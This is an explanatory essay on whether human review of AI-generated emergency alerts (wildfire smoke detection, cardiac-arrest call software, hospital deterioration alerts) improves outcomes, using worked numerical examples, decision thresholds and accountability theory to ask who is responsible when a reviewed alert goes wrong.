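# Human review of AI alerts in emergencies: whether it changes outcomes and who is accountable

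## From automated alert to human decision

Many emergency services now use software that monitors data for signs of an emergency, such as smoke in camera images, a likely cardiac arrest in the audio of an emergency call, or decline in a hospital patient's readings. The software scores each possible emergency and sends an alert when the score passes a set threshold. Often a trained reviewer, such as a dispatcher, fire officer, nurse or security officer, judges the alert before anyone acts on it.

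Services keep a reviewer partly because software makes mistakes that a trained person may catch, and partly because people want a person to answer for the decision. But in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

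### One alert, step by step

A hypothetical wildfire helps show who decides what. At 2:40 on an August morning in California, a power line drops sparks into dry grass, and a camera on a nearby hilltop records the first smoke. Months earlier, the fire agency and the camera network's engineers chose that hilltop and decided which valleys would have no camera.

A detection model then examines the image. It draws boxes around regions that resemble smoke or flame and gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1. In this case it draws three, with confidences of 0.41, 0.30 and 0.20. The developers had to choose a rule for turning the boxes into one score for the whole image. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compares several. The usual rule takes the highest confidence, which gives 0.41. Another, called noisy-OR, combines the confidences of all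 the boxes, which gives 1 − (0.59 × 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.67. If the threshold is 0.5, only noisy-OR produces an alert.

Someone also chose the threshold of 0.5. Sandireddy ran two public detectors on 4,306 test images and found that, at this threshold and with the highest-confidence rule, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. A confidence of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of fire, and it means different things in different models. An agency can instead start by deciding what share of fires it will tolerate missing, such as 5%. An engineer then runs the detector on images known to contain fire or smoke and sets the threshold so that only about that share of them score below it. With the highest-confidence rule, a 5% target put the threshold at about 0.28 for one detector and 0.42 for the other.

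Stricter limits on missed fires produce more false alarms. When Sandireddy allowed 5% of fires to go unnoticed, between 1.2% and 3.0% of harmless images set off an alarm, depending on the detector and the rule. When the limit was 1%, the range was 6.7% to 21.9%. Choosing a limit means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a fire, and a vendor or an agency manager makes that choice long before a reviewer sees an alert. The limit is also only an average across all images. With a 5% limit, the detectors still missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without flame, and faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. One detector gave a score of zero to a few images with real fire or smoke, so no usable threshold would have caught them.

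Many systems add a further check before they send an alert. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a detector that raised false alarms on 52% of harmless video clips. Requiring the signal to persist over time cut this to 4%, and the system still caught 23 of 24 real fires. Filters that judged single frames by colour, size and confidence only roughly halved false alarms on still images, and they reduced sensitivity from 89.7% to 53.6%. Requiring persistence delays the alert. In the invented case, the vendor set the wait at three minutes, so the alert reaches the agency's command centre at 2:43.

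One duty officer is on shift, because managers decided one was enough at night. She is on the radio with crews at another fire and opens the alert at 2:54. She studies the camera feed, judges that the plume is smoke, not fog, and sends two engines, as the agency's response plan specifies. This is close to real practice in California, where the cameras do not dispatch engines on their own, according to the fire-service news site FireRescue1. The engines arrive at 3:20. By then the fire has reached a row of houses, and eleven burn down.

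Months later, an inquiry collects the records. The computer log records the officer's eleven-minute delay to the second, but not the meeting at which someone set the threshold, the three-minute wait, or the staffing plan. An inquiry that relies only on the log will therefore find little besides the officer's delay. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person checks or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor the system's performance over many cases and then retrain it or reorganise the work around it. The duty officer's job covered only real-time oversight.

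### Measuring accuracy

Three measures describe how good an alert is, and they apply equally to a person's judgement. *Sensitivity* is the share of real emergencies that a system or person detects. The *false alarm rate* is the share of non-emergencies that the system or person flags. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged cases that are real emergencies.

A detector's false alarm rate is the share of harmless images it flags, which can be much lower than the share of its alerts that are false. Suppose a camera network takes 10,000 images in a night and 20 of them show smoke. A detector with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false alarm rate would flag 19 of those 20 images and about 200 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Because smoke is rare, only 19 of the roughly 219 alerts would be real, a positive predictive value of about 9%.

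*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies, including Blomberg and colleagues' randomised trial of software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest.

| | Software alert | Usual dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| False alarm rate | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

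The software caught more of the arrests, but more than four in five of its alerts were wrong. A service that sent its most urgent response to every alert would find more patients but would also tie up many ambulances unnecessarily. A human reviewer is meant to keep the extra detections and discard most of the false alarms, but a reviewer who rejects alerts too readily will lose those detections too.

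### Who holds the power to decide

A reviewer *confirms* an alert by accepting it as real, *rejects* it by dismissing it, and *overrides* the system by deciding against its recommendation. All three require a *decision right*, the recognised power to launch, change or call off a response. Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision and the authority to override, and that services record the software's output, any override and the final decision so that auditors can check them.

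Formal authority to intervene may be of little use when an overseer has to act. Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer also needs skill, willingness to step in, a correct picture of the situation, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. The duty officer had full authority over the alert at 2:43 but could not use it until 2:54.

Engineers have long asked how much to hand over to machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Emergency services have settled on roughly four ways of dividing work between machines and people.

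- **A separate review desk.** Nothing happens until a reviewer, who has no other connection to the case, confirms the alert. Example: a command centre officer checks a smoke alert and then sends engines.
- **An alert to the person already handling the case.** Example: a dispatcher who is talking to a caller sees a warning of possible cardiac arrest on the screen.
- **Vendor screening.** The vendor's staff look first and pass on what they believe, and the agency then decides. Example: a camera company's analysts discard fog and dust before a county fire service receives anything.
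- **Automatic action.** The system acts without a reviewer, or a person has only a short time to cancel. Example: a building's alarm calls the fire brigade unless a guard cancels it within three minutes.

The table shows who can usually do what.

| Arrangement | Start the response | Stop it beforehand | Reverse it once under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate review desk | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer or commander at the scene |
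| Alert to the person handling the case | That person, with or without an alert | That person | That person or the crew |
| Vendor screening | Agency reviewer | Vendor's staff or agency reviewer | Agency |
| Automatic action | The system, under preset rules | Nobody, or a person with a cancel button | Operators, if the action is reversible |

The effect of a missed alert depends on how alerts reach the people who act on them. A dispatcher who is already on the phone about a patient can recognise a cardiac arrest without help from the software. An officer at a separate desk may have no reason to look at a particular hillside until an alert arrives, so a fire that the software misses may go unnoticed until someone calls. If a vendor screens the alerts first, the agency also cannot override the vendor's rejections, because it never sees them.

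Automatic action suits emergencies that leave no time for review. ShakeAlert, the earthquake warning system on the US West Coast, detects an earthquake that has already begun and tries to warn people before the shaking reaches them. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs the system, explains in its *Earthquake Early Warning Overview* that ShakeAlert sends a message when an earthquake is large enough to meet preset thresholds. The message can automatically slow a train or close a valve. On December 4, 2025, the system warned of a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened. Operators can restart a train after a false alert, but they cannot take back a warning that has already reached people's phones. In *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), USGS traced the error to false readings from five stations, three of which had communication faults,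 and acknowledged that the software's safeguards had been insufficient.

Writers on AI policy have names for these differences. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "human-in-the-loop" for a person who takes an active part in the decisions, "human-on-the-loop" for one who monitors a system that runs by itself and steps in when needed, and "human-in-command" for an arrangement in which people keep ultimate authority over the system. It also notes that review can cause delay in emergencies. The labels are useful for regulation but too coarse here, because a review desk, a dispatcher with a warning on the screen and a vendor's analyst are all "in the loop" but hold quite different powers.

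### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

After the eleven houses burn, people will ask who is responsible. They may mean any of three things.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines and disciplinary measures to a career ruined by bad publicity. Consequences need not be imposed, but Bovens requires that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. If an agency published its alert log on a website, it would be transparent, but it would be accountable only if a particular body could question it about the log.

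Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which depends on what they knew and what they could have done. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it.

In the hypothetical fire, all three fall on different parties. The duty officer is accountable because she must explain to an inquiry, which can recommend discipline, why she took eleven minutes to open the alert. But she was directing crews in danger and had no good way to open it sooner. If her managers had read two internal warnings that one officer could not cover an August night and still left the staffing unchanged, most of the moral responsibility is theirs.

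Under section 850.2 of the California Government Code (1963), a public fire service and its employees are not liable for injuries that result from too few personnel, so neither the officer nor the fire service will pay for the houses because of thin staffing. A claim about how the officer handled the alert would instead fall under section 815.2 of the same code (1963), which makes a public body liable for its employee's wrongful acts at work, generally unless the employee is immune. The power company, which had no part in the alert, the review or the dispatch, must pay for the houses even if its line met every safety rule. Legal Planet's *Wildfire Liability in California* (2025) explains the doctrine, inverse condemnation, which comes from the state constitution's protection of private property and applies to utilities as it does to government. Other states with frequent wildfires do not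 attach such strict liability to the doctrine, according to Cal Advocates (2023), California's advocate for utility customers.

An organisation can also owe an explanation when no individual has done anything wrong. *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025) reported that five members of Congress had written to the director of the Geological Survey to ask what caused the false warning and what safeguards existed. The system's operations lead had already said, "Nobody dropped the ball" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). That may well be true, but the lawmakers were still entitled to an answer.

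### The two questions for the evidence

Whether review changes outcomes involves two questions: whether the reviewer improves on the alert alone, and whether the alert improves on the reviewer alone. To answer the first, researchers have to compare reviewed alerts with the same alerts acted on directly, and for the second they have to compare reviewers who receive alerts with reviewers who do not. The cardiac arrest figures above compare the software's accuracy with that of usual dispatch, so they are not evidence on either question.

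The effect of giving officers alerts can differ from the effect of having officers review them. Imagine a month with 20 fires. Officers who rely on phone calls alone send engines to 14 of them in time. Officers who also review camera alerts reach 17, with 10 wasted trips. Sending engines to every alert would reach 19, with 200 wasted trips. The alerts therefore help officers reach three more fires. Compared with responding to every alert, the officers' review avoids 190 wasted trips but reaches two fewer fires, which may or may not be a worthwhile trade-off. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" only for the most demanding case, in which person and machine together do better than either alone.

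Most studies compare people who receive an alert with people who don't. In the imagined month, this comparison would show the three extra fires but could not show the two missed because of human review.

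## What human review can add, in theory

Under stated assumptions, we can calculate what result to expect from comparing reviewed alerts with the same alerts acted on directly. The simplest approach is to treat the AI as a first test and the reviewer as a second, applied only to the cases the AI has flagged. Doctors often use tests in sequence like this. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of latent tuberculosis, for which a clinic can offer everyone a skin test and run a laboratory test only on those who test positive.

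### Review as a second test

Under review before action, an emergency gets a response only if the model flags it and the reviewer then confirms the alert. The two rates therefore multiply:

- Sensitivity of the whole = the model's sensitivity × the share of true alerts that the reviewer confirms.
- False alarm rate of the whole = the model's false alarm rate × the share of false alerts that the reviewer confirms.

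*Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tests for neglected tropical diseases, gives equivalent formulas for two medical tests in a row. Neither share can exceed 1, so review can lower both rates but can't raise either. Even with a perfect reviewer, the whole system is only as sensitive as the model, because the reviewer never sees a fire that triggers no alert.

In an invented example, a model flags 90 of 100 real fires and also raises 900 false alerts. A reviewer then confirms 95% of the true alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones, which leaves an average of 85.5 true alerts and 90 false ones.

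| | Engines go to every alert | Engines go to confirmed alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Fires reached | 90 | 85.5 |
| Fires missed by the model | 10 | 10 |
| Fires wrongly rejected | 0 | 4.5 |
| False dispatches | 900 | 90 |
| Positive predictive value | 9.1% | 48.7% |

If the cameras took 45,000 harmless images in the same period, the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 85.5%.

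### When review pays

The reviewer in the example prevents 810 false dispatches but wrongly rejects 4.5 real fires, a ratio of 180 to 1. Leaving aside delay and staff time, review is therefore worthwhile if wrongly rejecting one fire does less harm than 180 false dispatches.

There are ten false alerts for every true one, and the reviewer is 18 times as likely to reject a false alert as a true one (90% against 5%). Multiplying ten by 18 gives the break-even figure of 180. If the vendor improves the model so that it raises only one false alert for every true one, the break-even figure for the same reviewer falls to 18. Review is therefore harder to justify with a better model, unless the reviewer improves too.

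The Calculation so far omits staff time and delay. If each review takes staff time worth a twentieth of a false dispatch, the 990 reviews add a cost of 49.5. If review also delays the response to every confirmed fire by a few minutes, and the extra damage is worth two false dispatches per fire, that adds another 171. Together, these costs reduce the saving from 810 to 589.5 and the break-even cost of a rejected fire from 180 to 131. Delay has a large effect because it applies to every real fire, including those the reviewer judges correctly. If the damage from delay were worth nine false dispatches per fire, review would do more harm than good even if wrongly rejected fires cost nothing.

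However, if a reviewer rejects an alert about a real fire, a driver or a neighbour may soon phone it in, which limits the harm to the damage done in the meantime. Suppose a rejected fire does as much harm as 400 false dispatches if nobody reports it for hours, and as much as 30 if somebody phones it in after fifteen minutes. If people phone in four out of five that quickly, the average is 104 (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 400), which is below the break-even point of 131, so review is worthwhile. If they phone in only half, the average is 215 and review does more harm than good. Because people are more likely to report a fire quickly near a town at noon than in an empty forest at three in the morning, an equally accurate reviewer could be useful in the first case and harmful in the second.

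### What breaks the simple model

The formulas hold only if the reviewer's rates come from real alerts. Rates measured on a training set of ordinary images can mislead, because the harmless images that a model flags are the ones that look like smoke, such as fog and dust, and these are likely to fool a person as well. Suppose officers reject 90% of harmless images in training but only 60% of the harmless images that the model flags. Review then avoids 540 false dispatches instead of 810, positive predictive value reaches only 19.2%, and the break-even figure drops from 180 to 120, before counting delay and staff time.

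Statisticians correct for this with a covariance term, which measures how much more often two tests agree than they would by chance. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, gives the formula. In the fire example, with a covariance of 0.006, the combined false alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.006, or 0.8%, four times the rate for independent errors.

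Agreement between reviewer and model is more helpful when the fire is real. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among cases the first flagged and less sensitive among those it missed. A fire clear enough for the model to detect is usually clear to the officer too. But if she also searched the images the model did not flag, she would find fewer of the missed fires than her usual accuracy suggests.

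Shared errors can have a large effect. In data from Fanshawe and colleagues' review, patients took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first round correctly cleared about 90% of the people without cancer and wrongly flagged 129. An independent second test of the same quality would have cleared about 116 of those 129, but the repeat cleared only 66. Repeating an identical test is an extreme case, but an officer who sees only the frame that the model scored is in a similar position.

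Alerts may also have to queue for review. In the example, the 990 alerts are spread evenly, but a lightning storm may produce fifteen at once. If one reviewer spends two minutes on each, the last alert waits 28 minutes and the average wait is 14. Storms also start real fires, so the longest waits may come when delay does the most damage.

Reviewers can also judge alerts differently when true ones are rare. Psychologists have studied this in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found that people become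 much readier to answer "absent" when targets are rare, with no consistent loss in their ability to tell targets from other things. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Feedback normally helps people improve, but when targets are rare, most of it confirms that nothing was there. Experience doesn't seem to prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners and has been hard to reduce.

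In the fire example, only one alert in eleven is real. If a few months of mostly false alerts led the reviewer to confirm 70% of true alerts instead of 95%, and to reject 97% of false ones instead of 90%, review would miss 27 fires to avoid 873 false dispatches. The break-even figure would fall to 32. Reviewers may also drift the other way and start confirming whatever the model flags, which is called automation bias. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) argue in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that trials should measure such changes over time. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with these changes.

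The best alert threshold also depends on the reviewer's habits. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator who checks automated alarms in a cockpit or control room, where the operator's judgments and the alarms are based on partly overlapping evidence. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and operator together.

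In the fire example, suppose a lower threshold lets the model flag 97 fires instead of 90, but false alerts rise from 900 to 3,000. If engines go to every alert, there are 300 more false dispatches for each extra fire caught. If a reviewer still confirms 95% of real fires and rejects 90% of false alerts, there are only about 32. So a threshold that is too low for the model alone may be suitable when a reviewer checks its alerts. But the reviewer now has 3,097 alerts to judge, of which about 3% are real, and is unlikely to stay as accurate. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend considering the operator's workload when setting the alarm threshold.

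### How sure a reviewer should be

So far the reviewer has had fixed rates. In practice she looks at an image, forms a view of how likely a fire is, and has to decide how likely is likely enough. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *M* the harm from rejecting a real one, and *F* the cost of a false dispatch. Rejecting the alert costs *p* × *M* on average, and confirming it costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Confirming is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

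*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*/*F*)

Medicine has the same rule. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) describe Pauker and Kassirer's version, in which *M* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *F* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* illustrates it with malaria and cancer. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

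If rejecting an alert about a real fire does 50 times the harm of a false dispatch, an officer should send engines whenever the chance of fire is above 1/51, or about 2%. She should therefore send them at a 5% chance, even though 19 out of 20 such dispatches will find no fire. Confirming only the alerts she believes would be a serious mistake, because she would reject others that warrant sending engines.

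The earlier figure of 180 also follows from this rule. The benefit and harm of rejecting a group of alerts are equal when the share of real fires among them equals the threshold. The reviewer in the example rejected 814.5 alerts, of which 4.5, or 0.55%, were real. The threshold for a figure of 180 is 1/(1 + 180), which is also 0.55%.

This also changes how the search experiments should be interpreted. When fires are rarer, the same grey smudge is less likely to be smoke, so a reviewer is right to ask for stronger evidence. She makes a mistake only if she rejects alerts whose probability of being real is still above the threshold, which is easy to do when the threshold is 2%.

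The rule is for a reviewer who cannot learn more before deciding. An officer who can turn a second camera towards the plume has a third option, which is to wait for the new view. Waiting is worthwhile if that view could change her decision and the delay would do less harm than the mistakes it prevents.

#### When penalties distort the threshold

*M* and *F* are harms to society, but the reviewer also has her own job to think about. Suppose her employer punishes a rejected fire *a* times as heavily as the harm warrants, and a false dispatch *b* times as heavily. If she acts to keep her own expected penalty low, her threshold becomes:

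*p* > 1 / (1 + (*a*/*b*) × *M*/*F*)

If rejecting a real fire is 50 times as bad as a false dispatch, the right threshold is 2%. A reviewer who is punished ten times as much as she should be for rejected fires (*a* = 10, *b* = 1) will confirm anything above 0.2%. She will confirm nearly every alert, so review adds delay while removing few false dispatches. If she is instead over-punished for false dispatches (*a* = 1, *b* = 10), her threshold is 16.7%. The average alert in the example has a 9.1% chance of being real, so she will reject it unless the image raises that chance above 16.7%. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters in this model, so doubling both would not change her decisions.

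Related work in medicine changes the same terms for other reasons. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much the decision-maker minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* replaces benefit and harm with regret over failing to give a necessary treatment and regret over giving a harmful one. A reviewer who dreads one error more than the other could therefore drift from the right threshold even without a formal penalty.

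### Sending only some cases to a person

A service can let the AI system handle some alerts itself and refer only the rest to a person. This is selective referral, which computer scientists call "learning to defer". *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the field back to Chow's 1970 work on systems that may decline to answer but incur a penalty when they do.

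Suppose that 70 of the 990 alerts in the example have very high scores, and that 50 of these are real. If the reviewer's rates are the same as before, reviewing this group avoids 18 false dispatches but rejects 2.5 real fires, so it breaks even if rejecting one fire is as bad as about 7 false dispatches. The other 920 alerts include 40 real fires. Reviewing them avoids 792 false dispatches and rejects 2 real fires, so the break-even figure is 396. If rejecting a real fire is as bad as 100 false dispatches, the agency should send engines to the first group at once and have the reviewer judge only the second. Based on the overall break-even figure of 180, reviewing every alert would seem worthwhile, even though reviewing the high-scoring group does more harm than good.

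The system can also refer images that scored just below the alert threshold. The reviewer can then catch some fires that the model would have missed, which she cannot do if she sees only alerts.

Recent theory also accounts for the time cases wait for human review. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) study social media platforms, which commonly send a post to a human moderator if its estimated harmfulness lies between two fixed thresholds. They show that fixed thresholds can be inefficient because the numbers of posts and available moderators fluctuate. They propose referring a post when the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the loss from delaying the review of other posts.

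*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best rule for a similar problem, in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system should refer a question if the expected penalty for a machine error exceeds the penalty for review plus the penalty for lengthening the queue. If the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for a referral, the system should refer every answer that is less than 95% likely to be right. If a backlog raises the referral penalty to 20, it should refer only answers that are less than 80% likely to be right.

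Their model assumes that experts are always right. Emergency reviewers make mistakes, so the benefit of referring alerts to them also has to outweigh the errors they add. If a rule skips review when the queue is long, the agency has to decide in advance whether to send engines to the unreviewed alerts or drop them. During a storm, it may not have enough engines to send.

Selective referral also makes it harder to learn how accurate the machine is. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the machine's answers can be checked only on referred questions. If the system overestimates the machine's accuracy on one type of question, it stops referring that type and the mistake goes undetected. Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. A fire agency has this problem mainly with alerts the system drops, because it may never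 learn whether they were real. When an alert is acted on without review, the crews sent to it will find out.

### When the pair beats both

Under selective referral, one decision-maker judges each case. Other theorists ask when a person and a machine judging the same case will be more accurate together than either is alone.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give an exact condition for a person and a machine to be more accurate together than either is alone. It applies when the machine is more accurate than the person and the final decision never departs from a judgement they share. The pair then does better than both if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. They checked this against seven sets of clinical data, in which experts made a diagnosis, saw a machine's advice and then decided. In three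 of the seven, the pair was more accurate than either alone.

In the other four cases, the machine was more accurate than the reviewers, and their overrides were wrong at least as often as they were right. For example, when radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the machine and kept their own view, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. Their accuracy with the machine's help was 77%, compared with 76% on their own and 80% for the machine alone.

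This test counts all errors as equal, which emergency services can't do. In the fire example, the reviewer overrides the model correctly 810 times and wrongly 4.5 times, which is excellent by this test. But if wrongly rejecting a real fire does as much harm as 300 false dispatches, the overrides do more harm than good overall. For alerts, the test has to compare the harm that overrides prevent with the harm they cause.

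No formula for combining the two judgements can guarantee a gain. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers judges whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when a judge gives cases a 70% chance of being real, 70% of them are. It proves that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into a yes or no will sometimes be less accurate than either judge alone, unless it essentially always follows the same judge. This applies to averaging the probabilities and to trusting whichever judge is more confident. A judge who is right 95% of the time when 95% sure may be right far less often when the other judge disagrees.

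The theorem leaves one exception, in which one party decides and the other overrides only when certain. For example, an officer could override an alert when they can see that the "plume" is steam from a known factory chimney. For less clear cases, Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires joint data on both judges and the true outcomes. An agency would need to record the model's score, the reviewer's judgement and the true outcome for the same cases, including some that raised no alert.

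Such records can show whether a reviewer adds anything, but the reviewer also needs some way to do so. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) stresses that a gain from combining people and machines needs an identifiable source, such as access to different information. A fire officer might get that information from a second camera, a list of planned burns or a call from a resident.

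Without a separate source of evidence, the reviewer may count the same evidence twice. Suppose the odds of fire on a hillside are 1 to 1,000, and a grey smudge in the image makes fire 100 times as likely. That raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. The model raises an alert because of the same smudge. If the reviewer treats the alert as new evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by 100 again and gets 10 to 1, or about 91%.

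Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this error correlation neglect. In their framework, when the person and the machine draw on mostly different information, the machine's advice helps even a person who makes the error. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, and advice is worthwhile only from a stronger machine. When the overlap is large, it is always best to leave the decision to whichever of the two is better alone. In all three cases, if the machine keeps improving and people do not learn to use its advice better, the machine eventually does best by itself.

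## Who can fairly be held responsible for a reviewed alert

When a reviewer rejects an alert about a real fire, the log holds her name and the time. Many people would say that she must answer for the damage because she had the last word. That view rests on four premises:

1. The reviewer had the authority to reject or confirm the alert.
2. She could know enough to judge it.
3. She had the time and capacity to do so.
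4. Nobody else's choice mattered more to the outcome.

If all four premises are true, the reviewer could have prevented the harm and the failure was mainly hers. The first three describe control, which most accounts of moral responsibility require. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that a person is responsible only if they know the facts surrounding the action, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. Gaube and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, described earlier, are similar. The fourth premise compares the reviewer with other people, so it can be false even when she had full control.

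### Three reviewers

In the first of three invented cases, a dispatcher is talking to a woman whose husband has collapsed. An alert for cardiac arrest appears, and the dispatcher has thirty seconds to give the call a priority. The caller says her husband is breathing, so the dispatcher rejects the alert. In fact he is gasping, as people often do in the first minutes of a cardiac arrest, and he dies.

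During a twelve-hour shift, a hospital nurse receives forty alerts about deteriorating patients. She rejects the thirty-first after a look at the screen, and the patient turns out to have sepsis.

An analyst at a camera company sees one still image with a grey patch above a ridge. He has no deadline. He rejects the alert as fog, but the patch is smoke.

All three had the authority to reject an alert. The analyst had the most, because the fire agency cannot override his rejections. The nurse had less power than her title suggests. She could dismiss an alert, but if she had confirmed it, a doctor would still have had to order treatment.

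The premise about knowledge is weakest for the analyst. Fog and smoke can look the same in a single frame, but a minute of video may show whether the patch rises from one point. The analyst could not have known enough if the company gave him no video, but his ignorance is his own fault if the video was one click away and he did not open it. The dispatcher could have learned more by asking whether the man's chest was rising regularly. The nurse could have learned much more at the bedside, so her responsibility depends on whether she had time to go there.

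If a proper check takes ten minutes, forty checks would take 400 minutes, more than half the shift, on top of her other work. She has to judge many alerts from the screen, and any manager who does the sum will know it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops where participants worked under similar pressure, with 20 minutes to check 82 student test answers graded by a system, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Thirty seconds is also short, but it is enough for one question. The third premise therefore barely holds for the dispatcher, provided that her service trained her to ask that question.

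One way to test the fourth premise is to imagine another competent person in the same post. If most trained dispatchers would have asked about the man's chest, this dispatcher's choice made the difference, and much of the responsibility is hers. If most nurses with forty alerts would also have rejected the thirty-first from the screen, a different nurse would probably not have helped the patient, but a second nurse on the ward might have. In that case, the staffing decision mattered more than the nurse's. The analyst's responsibility depends on who decided that he should see only a still image.

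In defense of the common view, the nurse had this patient's readings in front of her, while her managers knew only that somebody would probably be missed. She therefore had a duty to the patient that the managers did not have, but only to the extent that she had time to read and check those readings.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

The nurse's position is familiar to economists who study firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior can always overrule it. The more effort the superior puts in, the more likely she is to learn what each project is worth. If she learns this, she picks the project she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes,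 because a project she picked blindly could be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior still has the right to decide.

When the model is applied to alerts, the reviewer is the superior and the detection system is the subordinate. Software has no interests of its own, so any conflict of interest lies with the people who set it up. A vendor, for example, may fear a publicised miss more than the agency's wasted trips. Suppose the nurse can check ten of her forty alerts at the bedside. She decides the other thirty by the score on the screen, confirming the high ones and rejecting those just above the threshold. She has formal authority over all forty decisions but real authority over only the ten she checks, because the people who designed the score largely control the rest.

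Aghion and Tirole show that overload moves real authority to the subordinate. In their model, a superior divides her attention among several subordinates. If the burden of attention rises with the square of her total attention, and the subordinates' own effort stays the same, her chance of being informed about any one case is inversely proportional to the number of cases. Going from ten alerts to forty would cut that chance to a quarter, with no change in her formal powers.

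Urgency also discourages checking. The superior can delay a project to investigate it, but she loses some of its benefit while she waits. The shorter the period in which the project is useful, the sooner she stops investigating and approves it. If the period is short enough, she approves without checking. In an emergency, a reviewer who knows little may instead reject by habit, because most alerts are false. In both cases, the reviewer has the right to decide but adds no judgement about the particular patient or fire.

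If responsibility depends on control, it should follow real authority. Aghion and Tirole note that legal specialists increasingly favour applying this principle to companies, so that directors and parent firms carry more liability when they oversee fewer activities. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who handles five alerts a night bears more responsibility for each alert than one who handles forty.

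### When nobody had enough control

When the reviewer lacked control, it may be that nobody else had it either. Matthias notes that people usually hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not. This practice does not fit machines that keep learning in use, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer's method was sound. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to be blamed fairly.

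Matthias rejects human review as a way to close the responsibility gap. The example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. Matthias also argues that supervision is impossible when a machine has information that the operator lacks or works too fast for the operator to follow.

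This objection applies only partly to alerts. A fire agency buys software because nobody can watch every camera, but an officer can still judge one image well. She can therefore check the alerts but not all the images that raised none, so a gap in responsibility is most likely when the software misses a fire.

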